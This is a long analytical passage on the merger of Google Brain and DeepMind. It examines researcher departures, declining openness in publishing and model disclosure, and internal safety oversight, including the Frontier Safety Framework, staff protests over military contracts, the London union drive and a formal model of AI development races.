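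Zeki also found that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors, or 45%, have left in the roughly five years since it came out in 2021. A company that keeps 78% of its people every two years loses about 46% in five. The AlphaFold team's losses are therefore roughly what one would expect from DeepMind's ordinary turnover, although long-serving staff usually leave less often than new ones.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse, and 8 times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. If these figures compare the number of moves, they partly reflect the companies' sizes. If one lab has five times as many engineers as another, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other, five engineers leave the larger lab for each one who leaves the smaller. SignalFire didn't mention adjusting for this.

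### Leaving size, leaving a parent company or following money

People who left Google DeepMind may have wanted a smaller organisation, one without a parent company, or more money. Differences between their main destinations help to separate these motives.

| Destination | Large? | Part of a bigger business? | Main financial attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI (39% of leavers) | Yes | No | Shares before a stock market listing |
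| Meta (21%) | Yes | Yes | Very large pay offers |
| New labs | No | No | Founders' or early employees' shares |

Dislike of large organisations can't explain most of the moves, because at least 60% of leavers went to one. OpenAI and Anthropic are also becoming more like ordinary big companies, so someone who joins either to escape corporate life may be disappointed. SignalFire found in 2026 that leading AI labs, among which it counted Google DeepMind, had a larger share of their staff in recruitment, finance and legal work than the technology giants did.

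A wish to leave a parent company would explain the moves to OpenAI, Anthropic and the new labs, but not the fifth of leavers who went to Meta. Researchers' reasons for disliking the parent also matter. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg that inside Google "every TPU has three suitors". Search, cloud customers and researchers all need the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also have paying customers, but they don't have a search engine to protect. Some researchers may want to work for a large organisation that does one thing.

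Money is the only attraction that all three destinations share. But an employer usually has to offer more money to hire a researcher away from another, so most moves would come with higher pay whatever the reason for them. If people join Anthropic and OpenAI mainly to get shares before a listing, fewer should join once those companies' shares trade publicly. If they join mainly for the work, the listing shouldn't make much difference.

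### From universities to companies

Researchers were moving to large employers long before the mergers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on employment and pay to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Researchers began leaving universities at a faster rate around 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, and the increase came from young researchers joining established companies.

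People who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, and their pay rose by 63% compared with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. This seems to be good evidence that researchers will accept a large organisation and less freedom to publish in exchange for higher pay, but we can't tell how many would have accepted without the extra money.

It also isn't mainly about merged labs. The researchers counted a company as established only if it was at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Going by their founding years, Google reached that age only in 2018 and Facebook hadn't reached it by 2019. For most of the period, the established group would have contained companies more like IBM and Microsoft.

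Moves also depend on who gets an offer. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Acceptance helps companies notice researchers, but it probably doesn't make those researchers like large companies more.

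Researchers' bargaining power is very uneven. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. At the top of the market, pay can outweigh everything else about a job. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

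### Workers who didn't choose their new employer

Brain's staff hadn't applied to work at Google DeepMind, and people in that position may be more likely to leave. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) studied a similar group, employees of start-ups that were bought by other companies. Unlike ordinary recruits, most of these employees don't choose their new employer, because they have no say in the sale. Kim argued that many therefore end up in a company that doesn't suit them.

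Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that 33% of acquired workers left in the first year after a sale, compared with 12% of ordinary recruits with similar skills and experience. If that comparison is fair, the sale caused nearly two-thirds of the departures, rather than the usual difficulty of starting a new job. Kim explained in an article reposted by Recruiting News Network that his data covered 3,700 acquisitions in the United States from 1990 to 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary recruits.

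Google's merger probably had a smaller effect. The acquired workers had chosen a start-up and suddenly found themselves at a big company, and some received a payout that made it easier to quit. Brain's staff already worked for Google and kept the same pay system and often the same desks. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of Kim's study, also suggests that acquired workers may have an advantage over other recruits because of what they built up together at their old company.

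People who know each other well can also leave together. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic, and three colleagues left with Dean. Counting Jumper and Dean, those seven departures may reflect only two or three independent decisions.

### How the numbers can mislead

Large companies can usually outbid small ones, so job moves make them look more popular than they are. Pay can also hide researchers' wish for freedom, since industry jobs that allow publication pay about 20% less than similar jobs that forbid it, according to research that Sanders and Schneier cite. Founders' shares, by contrast, make small labs look more popular than they would be if the money were the same.

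Shares can also delay departures. Employees often lose part of their shares if they leave too early, so an unhappy researcher may wait a year or two. Kahn thinks Google has given some researchers shares that they receive on a faster schedule, which makes staying more rewarding but also lets them leave sooner without losing much. The timing of a wave of departures may therefore depend more on when people receive their shares than on anything their managers did.

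Non-compete terms stop people from joining a rival for a set period after they leave. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict ones to keep researchers. Because of these terms, some researchers who want to leave stay, others leave later, and some may move to work that doesn't compete with their old employer. California generally doesn't enforce non-competes but British courts can, so DeepMind's London staff may seem more loyal than their colleagues in Mountain View even if both groups are equally keen to leave.

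Job moves probably overstate how much researchers like big employers, because some researchers depend on work visas. Someone whose right to live in a country depends on a job can't easily resign to start a company, and a large lab has lawyers to handle the paperwork. This could affect many people, since the University of Chicago study found that researchers from China and India made up a growing share of AI researchers in American industry, though it didn't measure how many were on such visas.

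Compute has a similar effect. A researcher who would prefer a group of ten may join a lab of thousands because only the lab has the chips they need. Most of these distortions exaggerate the appeal of large organisations, so researchers probably like big groups less than the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI suggest.

Some people also move more than once. Between 2024 and June 2026, Barret Zoph left OpenAI to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI and left again. In a simple tally of moves, his two departures would count as evidence against large labs and his return as evidence for them.

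Finally, people who leave aren't typical of those who stay. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them dislike working on one big project. In a year, 60 of those 200 leave, along with 40 of the 800 who are happy with the project. Then 60% of the leavers dislike the big project, but only 20% of the original staff did. The people most likely to leave are also those with the best offers, who tend to be famous or work on something that investors want. Obscure researchers who are content and stay don't get news coverage.

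### What the moves say about the merger

Job moves can't show whether researchers proposed the merger, because people can propose something and leave later, as Dean did. They give a little more support to the idea that researchers welcomed it. Many of those who left chose OpenAI and Anthropic, so they evidently don't mind large, focused projects, at least for the pay on offer. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't become focused by merging two old research groups, and someone can like working on one big project without wanting their own group to be absorbed into another.

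Google may also have merged the groups to keep its researchers. Smith counted 20 top researchers behind Google's milestone papers who had left in the eight years to November 2023. But several of them had left to start small companies, and a bigger research group wouldn't obviously have kept them. When Google has tried to keep particular people since then, it has offered them money, shares and compute.

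The job moves best fit the weakest version of the claim, that many researchers accepted the merged group because their alternatives were worse. In April 2023, soon after Google's layoffs, few other employers could offer as many chips. By 2026 researchers could get compute, money and independence elsewhere, and Google DeepMind was losing far more people for each one it hired than before.

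## What consolidation does to openness

Freedom to publish drew many researchers to Google Brain, and some scientists will accept lower pay to have it. Google has restricted that freedom since 2023, when it merged its labs. Whether the merger was the reason depends partly on what openness means, because a lab can release one kind of information and keep another secret.

### Papers, code, weights and disclosure

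A paper explains a method and its results, and code lets other people run the method. Weights are the parameters of a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and adapt it without paying for the training run. Disclosure covers facts about how a company built and tested a model, such as where the training text came from and how much compute the company used.

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper explained its findings but left out the underlying data, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from a chart.

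Companies also release weights without fully describing the data used to train them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download. None came with the account of its training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 out of 100, although both give away their models' weights. Writer, which sells access to its model and keeps the weights private, scored in the top three.

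*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. But these figures cover only published papers, so the share can also rise when companies publish less. If 60 of 100 papers share their code, and companies then stop publishing 20 of the other 40, the share rises to 75% even though no one has released more code.

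### Why a company gives its research away

Brain often published more at the top conferences than entire universities did. Modern Descartes thought Google allowed this for the prestige, because researchers could leave and take their knowledge with them anyway, and because publishing made useful fields grow. For instance, Google wanted computers to handle language better, and when it published the transformer in 2017, researchers everywhere started working on the problem. Sharing did Google little harm because hardly any other company had both a billion users and enough computers to serve them.

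Modern Descartes argued that in peacetime a company should pay to grow the whole market whenever its own gain exceeds the cost, but in wartime it also has to consider how much its competitors gain. The peacetime reasoning no longer applied once OpenAI had allied itself with Microsoft.

This can be written as a simple rule. Let *G* be the extra profit that a paper brings to the whole field, *s* Google's share of it, *r* the rivals' share, and *X* what Google gives up by publishing. If rivals are no threat, Google should publish when:

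*sG* > *X*

If rivals can use their profits to take Google's customers, each dollar they gain costs Google some amount *w*, and Google should publish only when:

(*s* − *wr*)*G* > *X*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper is worth $100 million to the field, giving it away costs Google $20 million, and *w* is 0.5.

Weak rivals (Google gets 40%, rivals 10%): $40m − $5m = $35m, so Google publishes

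Strong rivals (Google gets 30%, rivals 40%): $30m − $20m = $10m, so Google doesn't

In the second case, Google's own gain of $30 million still exceeds the $20 million cost, so it would have published if it could have ignored its rivals. The number of research groups inside Google isn't part of the calculation.

Google's other reasons for publishing have weakened less. It still needs to recruit, and researchers who leave, many of them for OpenAI and Anthropic, still take what they know with them. But a company may benefit from keeping a technique secret for even a few months. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the compute behind notable models more than doubles in six months, so a rival that learns a technique six months late is well behind.

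### How a merger could make a lab more or less open

A discovery is more likely to be published when two groups can each decide to publish it. Suppose Brain and DeepMind both discover the same technique, and each has a 70% chance of approving a paper about it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. After a merger there is only one decision, so the chance is 70%. The real difference was probably smaller, since both groups belonged to Google, and its lawyers and executives could have stopped either from publishing.

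Rivalry also encouraged the groups to publish. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and Google Research's announcement of PaLM came out within days of each other in spring 2022. A group that delayed publishing a result risked losing credit to another group in the same company. A merger removes that risk, though the merged lab can still lose credit to Meta or a university.

A merger can also change who loses when researchers publish. When a research group with no products publishes a paper, the group gets the prestige, while Search or Google Cloud loses customers if a competitor uses the idea. Google DeepMind now has Gemini and the Gemini app, so the person in charge of the researchers also loses out when a rival's chatbot improves. This seems to me the most plausible way the merger could have affected openness, but only if Google has strong rivals.

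Moving researchers onto a sensitive project reduces how much they can publish, even if the publication rules stay the same. Suppose Google approves 40% of papers about Gemini and 90% of papers about anything else. If a fifth of the papers are about Gemini, Google approves 80% of all papers. If three-fifths are, it approves 60%. Nolan cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors over the previous year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, but others went to genomics, nuclear fusion and enzyme design, where there is less reason for secrecy.

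A merger could instead make a lab more open. Before 2023, DeepMind's researchers were complaining about layers of approval, while Brain published freely. If the merged unit had adopted Brain's habits, the DeepMind half of its staff would have been able to publish more freely. A company can also give away useful by-products of one well-funded project. Since February 2024, Google has released the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models built with the same technology as Gemini, while keeping its best model private.

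Or a merger might change very little, because the parent company had always set the important rules.

### Google's rules for papers

Google was controlling its researchers' papers well before the merger, though to protect its reputation rather than its trade secrets. In 2020 it began requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying "sensitive topics" such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or gender. In at least three cases it asked authors not to portray its technology negatively, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

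Google began protecting its research secrets in February 2023, when Jeff Dean told his staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, The Washington Post reported that May. This was less than three months after ChatGPT's release and two months before Google merged Brain with DeepMind. Dean ran Google Research, which included Brain, so the more open of the two groups became more restrictive before the merger.

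In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind refused to release some papers at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

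Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The first decision is easy to understand, but the second is odd if the aim was to beat OpenAI. Perhaps Google didn't want to start a contest in which the companies published each other's faults.

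One current researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. That may be right, but the transformer is an extreme example, because few papers have helped a company's competitors so much.

DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider research community. In Nolan's account of the reply, DeepMind didn't dispute that there were delays. But seven people's accounts can't show how many papers DeepMind stopped, and those whose papers it stopped had the most reason to talk.

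The 2025 rules weren't obviously stricter than Dean's. An embargoed paper comes out after six months whether or not anyone has found a use for it, while under Dean's rule a paper with no product might never come out. Enforcement matters more than wording, and outsiders can't see how strictly Google applied either rule.

Nolan also reports that Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, thinks tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. In 2022–23 the lab made 49% of AI companies' research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. But many of the people who left went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish much less than Google does, so wanting to publish can't have been the main reason for most of those moves.

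### Counting the papers

If the merger made Google more secretive, Google should have published fewer papers after April 2023. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful count, covering papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

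By this measure, Google DeepMind produced 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. Google DeepMind produced almost two-thirds of the combined total for these three plus Meta and Microsoft. Company output fell in 2023–24, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind.

That timing fits the merger and Dean's rule equally well, so the count can't separate their effects. Strauss and colleagues grouped Google's papers with DeepMind's for the whole period, so their data can't show whether former Brain researchers or DeepMind's own staff were publishing less. They also found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so a fall in their count could mean that Google was hiding its work on chatbots while publishing as much as ever on other subjects.

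DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and Google, according to research by the start-up Zeta Alpha that Sifted cites. Google and DeepMind together must therefore have produced roughly a quarter or more, less any papers they wrote jointly. Strauss and colleagues counted a different set of papers in a different way, so comparing their figures with Zeta Alpha's can't show how output changed from before the merger to after it.

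Shares are also misleading because the field has grown so fast. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 12,520 papers from 2021 in the AI section of the main preprint server and 44,832 from 2025. A lab that posted the same number of papers in both years would have seen its share fall by 72% without becoming any more secretive. The language models they tested were right 86% to 91% of the time when sorting papers into academic and industry work, so a change of a few percentage points in a count like this may just be error.

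Coakley and colleagues found that companies' share of conference papers had been falling since a peak between 2018 and 2021, so the decline began before the merger. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, and suggests that big companies may be publishing through their own channels instead. If so, conference counts exaggerate how secretive companies have become. But paper counts also understate secrecy, because they treat a long technical report that leaves out important details as equal to one that includes them.

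### OpenAI closed without a merger

OpenAI became secretive without merging two research groups, as Google did with Brain and DeepMind. Liang and colleagues could list the sizes of OpenAI's early models: 0.12 billion parameters for GPT-1, 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and about 175 billion for GPT-3. In March 2023, a month before Google's merger, OpenAI stopped giving this information with GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

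Google did much the same. It published the sizes of Gopher and PaLM in 2021 and 2022, but in 2025 Stanford CRFM gave both Google and OpenAI zero points for basic information about their flagship models, a category that includes size and architecture. Both companies withheld these details, although only Google had merged its labs.

### Meta closed, then partly reopened

Meta seems to offer better evidence that consolidation leads to secrecy. FAIR built Llama while it was a separate lab, and Meta released the weights to researchers in February 2023 and later versions more widely. In 2025, Meta put all its AI groups into Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the merged lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was closed. Fortune (2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to its investment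 in Scale AI, the deal that brought in Alexandr Wang to run the new lab.

But four months after Muse Spark, the same lab under the same boss released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta also said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

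Meta's market position explains the two decisions better than its merged structure, which can't explain both. A company whose best model trails its rivals' gives up less by releasing it, and may gain outside developers and political support. On this view, Meta could close its models again if it took the lead.

### What the transparency scores add

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025. The table shows how six companies' scores changed, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), and what each company had done with its research groups.

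| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Mergers of research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | December 2025, after the scoring |
| Anthropic | −5 | None known |
| Google | −6 | April 2023, with more teams added in April 2024 |
| OpenAI | −14 | None known |
| Meta | −29 | Partial in January 2024, full at the end of June 2025 |
| Mistral | −37 | None known |

Google had consolidated more than any other company in the table by the time of the second score, but it lost fewer points than OpenAI or Mistral. Meta's score fell mostly before its full merger. The score was for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, when FAIR and the generative AI group were still separate.

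The falls in score are hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions between the two editions, kept 9 the same and made several of the others harder, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped preparing reports for the index, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. This probably explains some of Mistral's fall.

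Comparing Google with OpenAI is fairer, since both supplied reports both times and faced the same new questions. One of the index's authors took a job at Google in October 2025, but the scores were final by then. A bigger limitation is that the first edition came out in October 2023, six months after Google merged Brain and DeepMind, so the index can't show whether Google was more transparent before the merger.

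### Merger or competition

Competition seems to have caused most of the closure. Dean announced his rule before the merger and soon after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI hid the same facts as Google without merging any groups, and Meta changed its policy on weights while its structure stayed the same. Publishing also stopped being profitable for Google once rivals could use its ideas on a large scale.

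ITdaily dates the tightening at DeepMind to the 2023 merger, which is some evidence that the merger caused it. However, ChatGPT helped bring about both the merger and the secrecy, so the two would have appeared together even if neither had caused the other. If Google had kept Brain and DeepMind separate, Dean's rule would still have covered Brain, and Sundar Pichai would have had good reason to ask DeepMind for something similar.

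The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind probably contributed to the loss of openness. It ended the labs' rivalry for credit. When they were separate, a manager who wanted to delay a paper would sometimes have found that the other lab had already published the idea. The merger also put more researchers to work on a model that Google wanted to protect, and it made one organisation responsible for both the science and the product. A single body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, now approves the company's model releases, according to Google (2026).

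Papers on subjects far from Gemini would help to separate the effect of the merged lab's approval process from that of competition with OpenAI. Google has little competitive reason to delay a paper on weather forecasting, because OpenAI would gain little from it. If former Brain researchers have had as much trouble publishing on the weather as on language models, the approval process is more likely the cause.

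## What consolidation does to safety oversight

Safety oversight depends on who can examine an AI model, delay it or stop its use. When a company merges its research groups, fewer people may be in a position to object. But having fewer teams might also reduce competition between them, which would ease the pressure to cut corners. DeepMind's founders wanted the power to object long before the merger, and spent about seven years after selling the company trying to get it.

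### DeepMind's attempts to win a veto

When the founders sold DeepMind in 2014, they wanted Google to keep their technology away from military uses and to set up an ethics board. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* described a legal agreement that would give this board control of any AGI that DeepMind created, so Google couldn't have used it without the board's consent. But this veto would apply only once DeepMind had built AGI, and experts still disagree about what would count. Until then, the board couldn't have stopped Google from releasing an unsafe chatbot.

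Mustafa Suleyman pushed harder for a safety board than DeepMind's other founders, according to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. In 2015 DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, with Elon Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the guests. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. Hassabis thought they had double-crossed him. The board never became a working check on Google. Any lab that wants outside supervisors has a similar problem, because the people who know enough to supervise it are often the ones most able to start or fund a competitor.

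The founders then tried to make DeepMind a partly independent company, with a legal structure like a non-profit's, while Google kept funding its research. They told their staff about the plan in 2017. According to the Wall Street Journal, which reported the plan in 2021, they believed that no single company should control such powerful technology. Under the plan, DeepMind could have refused a request from Google at any time, without first having to show that it had built AGI. But Google would still have supplied most of its money and chips, so DeepMind could have refused only as often as Google would tolerate.

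Sundar Pichai objected, probably because the plan would have put his most advanced AI lab partly outside his control while he was turning Google into what he called an "AI-first" company. The talks ended in 2021. According to the Journal, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

| Design | What it could have refused | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
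| Ethics board, 2014 | Google's use of AGI | No power until AGI existed |
| Partly independent company, 2017 | Requests outside its agreement with Google | Google paid the bills |
| Council of executives, 2021 | Potentially any project | Members worked for the company they were checking |

DeepMind had no working veto to lose by the time of the merger in April 2023. But the merger tied its staff more closely to whatever Google sold. While Brain and DeepMind built separate models, Google could have sold Brain's to an army without involving DeepMind's researchers. Those researchers now belong to the single unit that builds Gemini, so any contract for Gemini includes their work.

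### Google DeepMind's safety bodies and rules

The merged unit brought together safety researchers as well as model builders. In early 2024 it created an organisation for AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), led by Anca Dragan. The organisation combined research on the long-term risks of AGI with work on safeguards for current Gemini models.

Senior staff review the work too. In 2025 Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends precautions against extreme risks. Both councils are internal, like the Launch Review forum, so a determined chief executive could presumably overrule them.

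When Google moved the responsibility team into its lobbying division in 2026, the team's testers became more independent of the people who build the models. But they now answer to executives whose job is to protect Google's interests with governments. It isn't clear whether these executives would be more receptive to bad news than the testers' previous bosses.

Google DeepMind's main rules for extreme risks are in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it published in May 2024 and revised in February and September 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels, points at which a model could do severe harm if Google took no precautions. For example, a model might be able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

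Google tests its models for early signs that they are nearing one of these levels, and sets the alert threshold low enough to leave time to react. If a model crosses that threshold, Google plans how to protect the weights from theft and how to limit what users can do. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google has to write a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that it has made the risk acceptably low. An internal body then decides whether the argument is good enough.

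The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a capability level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety cases to models that Google uses widely inside the company and that could greatly speed up AI research. That closed an important gap, because a dangerous model can do harm before any customer uses it.

The framework gives nobody outside Google the power to stop a release. The February 2025 version also warned that Google's adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Companies face pressure to attach such conditions because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. The report also found only limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures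 work over the long term.

### The missing document for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. Google said the release was experimental and promised the documentation later. A six-page card followed about three weeks after the release. Critics complained that it contained too little detail about testing for outsiders to judge whether Google had followed its own safety framework.

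That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, where AI companies promised to be open about how they test for severe risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

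The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google was waiting until the model was generally available to publish its safety documents, but the public was already using the model. A promise to publish these documents on release means little if a company can call a model experimental for as long as it likes.

Because of the merger, a single unit had built the model and written the safety framework, so the parliamentarians knew whom to blame. But that unit also controlled when the documents came out, and it was under pressure to catch up with OpenAI. A separate safety department might have been less tempted to publish late, provided its head wasn't also responsible for a launch.

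### What the staff could stop

Google's researchers have no formal veto, so they have relied on protest. This worked in 2018, when thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Later protests had less effect. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, TIME reported. Google abandoned the 2018 pledge in February 2025. Hassabis had wanted Google to keep DeepMind's technology away from armies in 2014, but in a post explaining the change, he and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

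Google's agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 allowed the military to use its model for "any lawful purpose", despite a letter opposing it from more than 580 employees. The Pentagon confirmed the deal on 1 May. Few of Google's researchers could expect access to the military's classified networks, so they were unlikely to be able to check how it used their model. The agreement also leaves lawmakers and courts, rather than Google, to set limits on that use.

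Alex Turner, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, resigned during the dispute, as did Sofia Liguori, a theoretical physicist who did research there. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Liguori thought the lab's military contracts didn't require enough human oversight of systems that can decide to kill people within seconds.

Liguori also made public the employment contract that DeepMind gave its researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Liguori looked for an equally strict clause at other leading labs and found none. The company is now considering changing existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. The clause matters for safety because people who leave over a danger can do little about it if they aren't allowed to describe it.

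### The London union drive

On 5 May 2026, DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* reports that they also asked Google to bring back the weapons pledge, set up independent ethics oversight and let people refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind's founders had asked for something close to an independent ethics body in 2014.

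The letter gave Google ten working days to reply, after which the organisers would seek recognition through the legal process and consider protests or research strikes. CWU members at the lab had voted 98% in favour of the request, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals*. Google, which said it had "always valued constructive dialogue with employees", told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Both statements about voting can be true, because the CWU had asked only its own members, not the whole office.

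Google turned down the request on 20 May and offered talks instead. It described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

By 1 December, about 1,200 London employees were close to holding a formal vote. The union will win if more people vote yes than no, and organisers hope more than half the office will take part. If 601 people voted, just over half, the union could win with 301 votes, about a quarter of the office.

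Winning union recognition wouldn't give anyone the right to refuse a project. Management argues that staff can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. British law requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays with a union that wins recognition this way, though Google could agree to more. The employees Steinhorn interviewed thought management had been timid about fighting the union since Liguori's revelations, so management may be willing to make some concessions.

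*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change in the law* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. A new law had given unions the right to enter workplaces, so this isn't much evidence that Google's attitude to unions has changed.

The merger may have given the staff more bargaining power. Before 2023, if DeepMind's researchers had gone on strike, Google could have carried on with Brain's models. Now a strike could delay the model behind most of Google's AI products. Liguori thinks the big AI companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance. But the vote covers only London. The person with the final say over Gemini works in California with a large team of his own, so Google might be able to keep going without the London staff for quite a while.

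### How a race makes AI less safe

Hassabis originally hoped to avoid a race. According to Mallaby's biography, he thought AI would be safest if the best researchers built it together on one team, and he imagined gathering them at a secluded research centre. OpenAI's founding ended that hope. The idea that fewer teams means less danger also appears in a well-known mathematical model.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by skimping on safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

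A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains:

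ε*se*/μ

But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a less safe AI. That costs it:

ε/*n*

Teams go on cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when:

*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity lowers *s*. A smaller μ also lowers *s*, because when the teams are nearly equal in ability, a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins.

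If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the second-best team, which trails the leader by a gap Δ, can still win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. This limit falls as the gap narrows, so a leader with a close rival has to take more risks.

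The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ is 2 and *e* is 1. In the middle column, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

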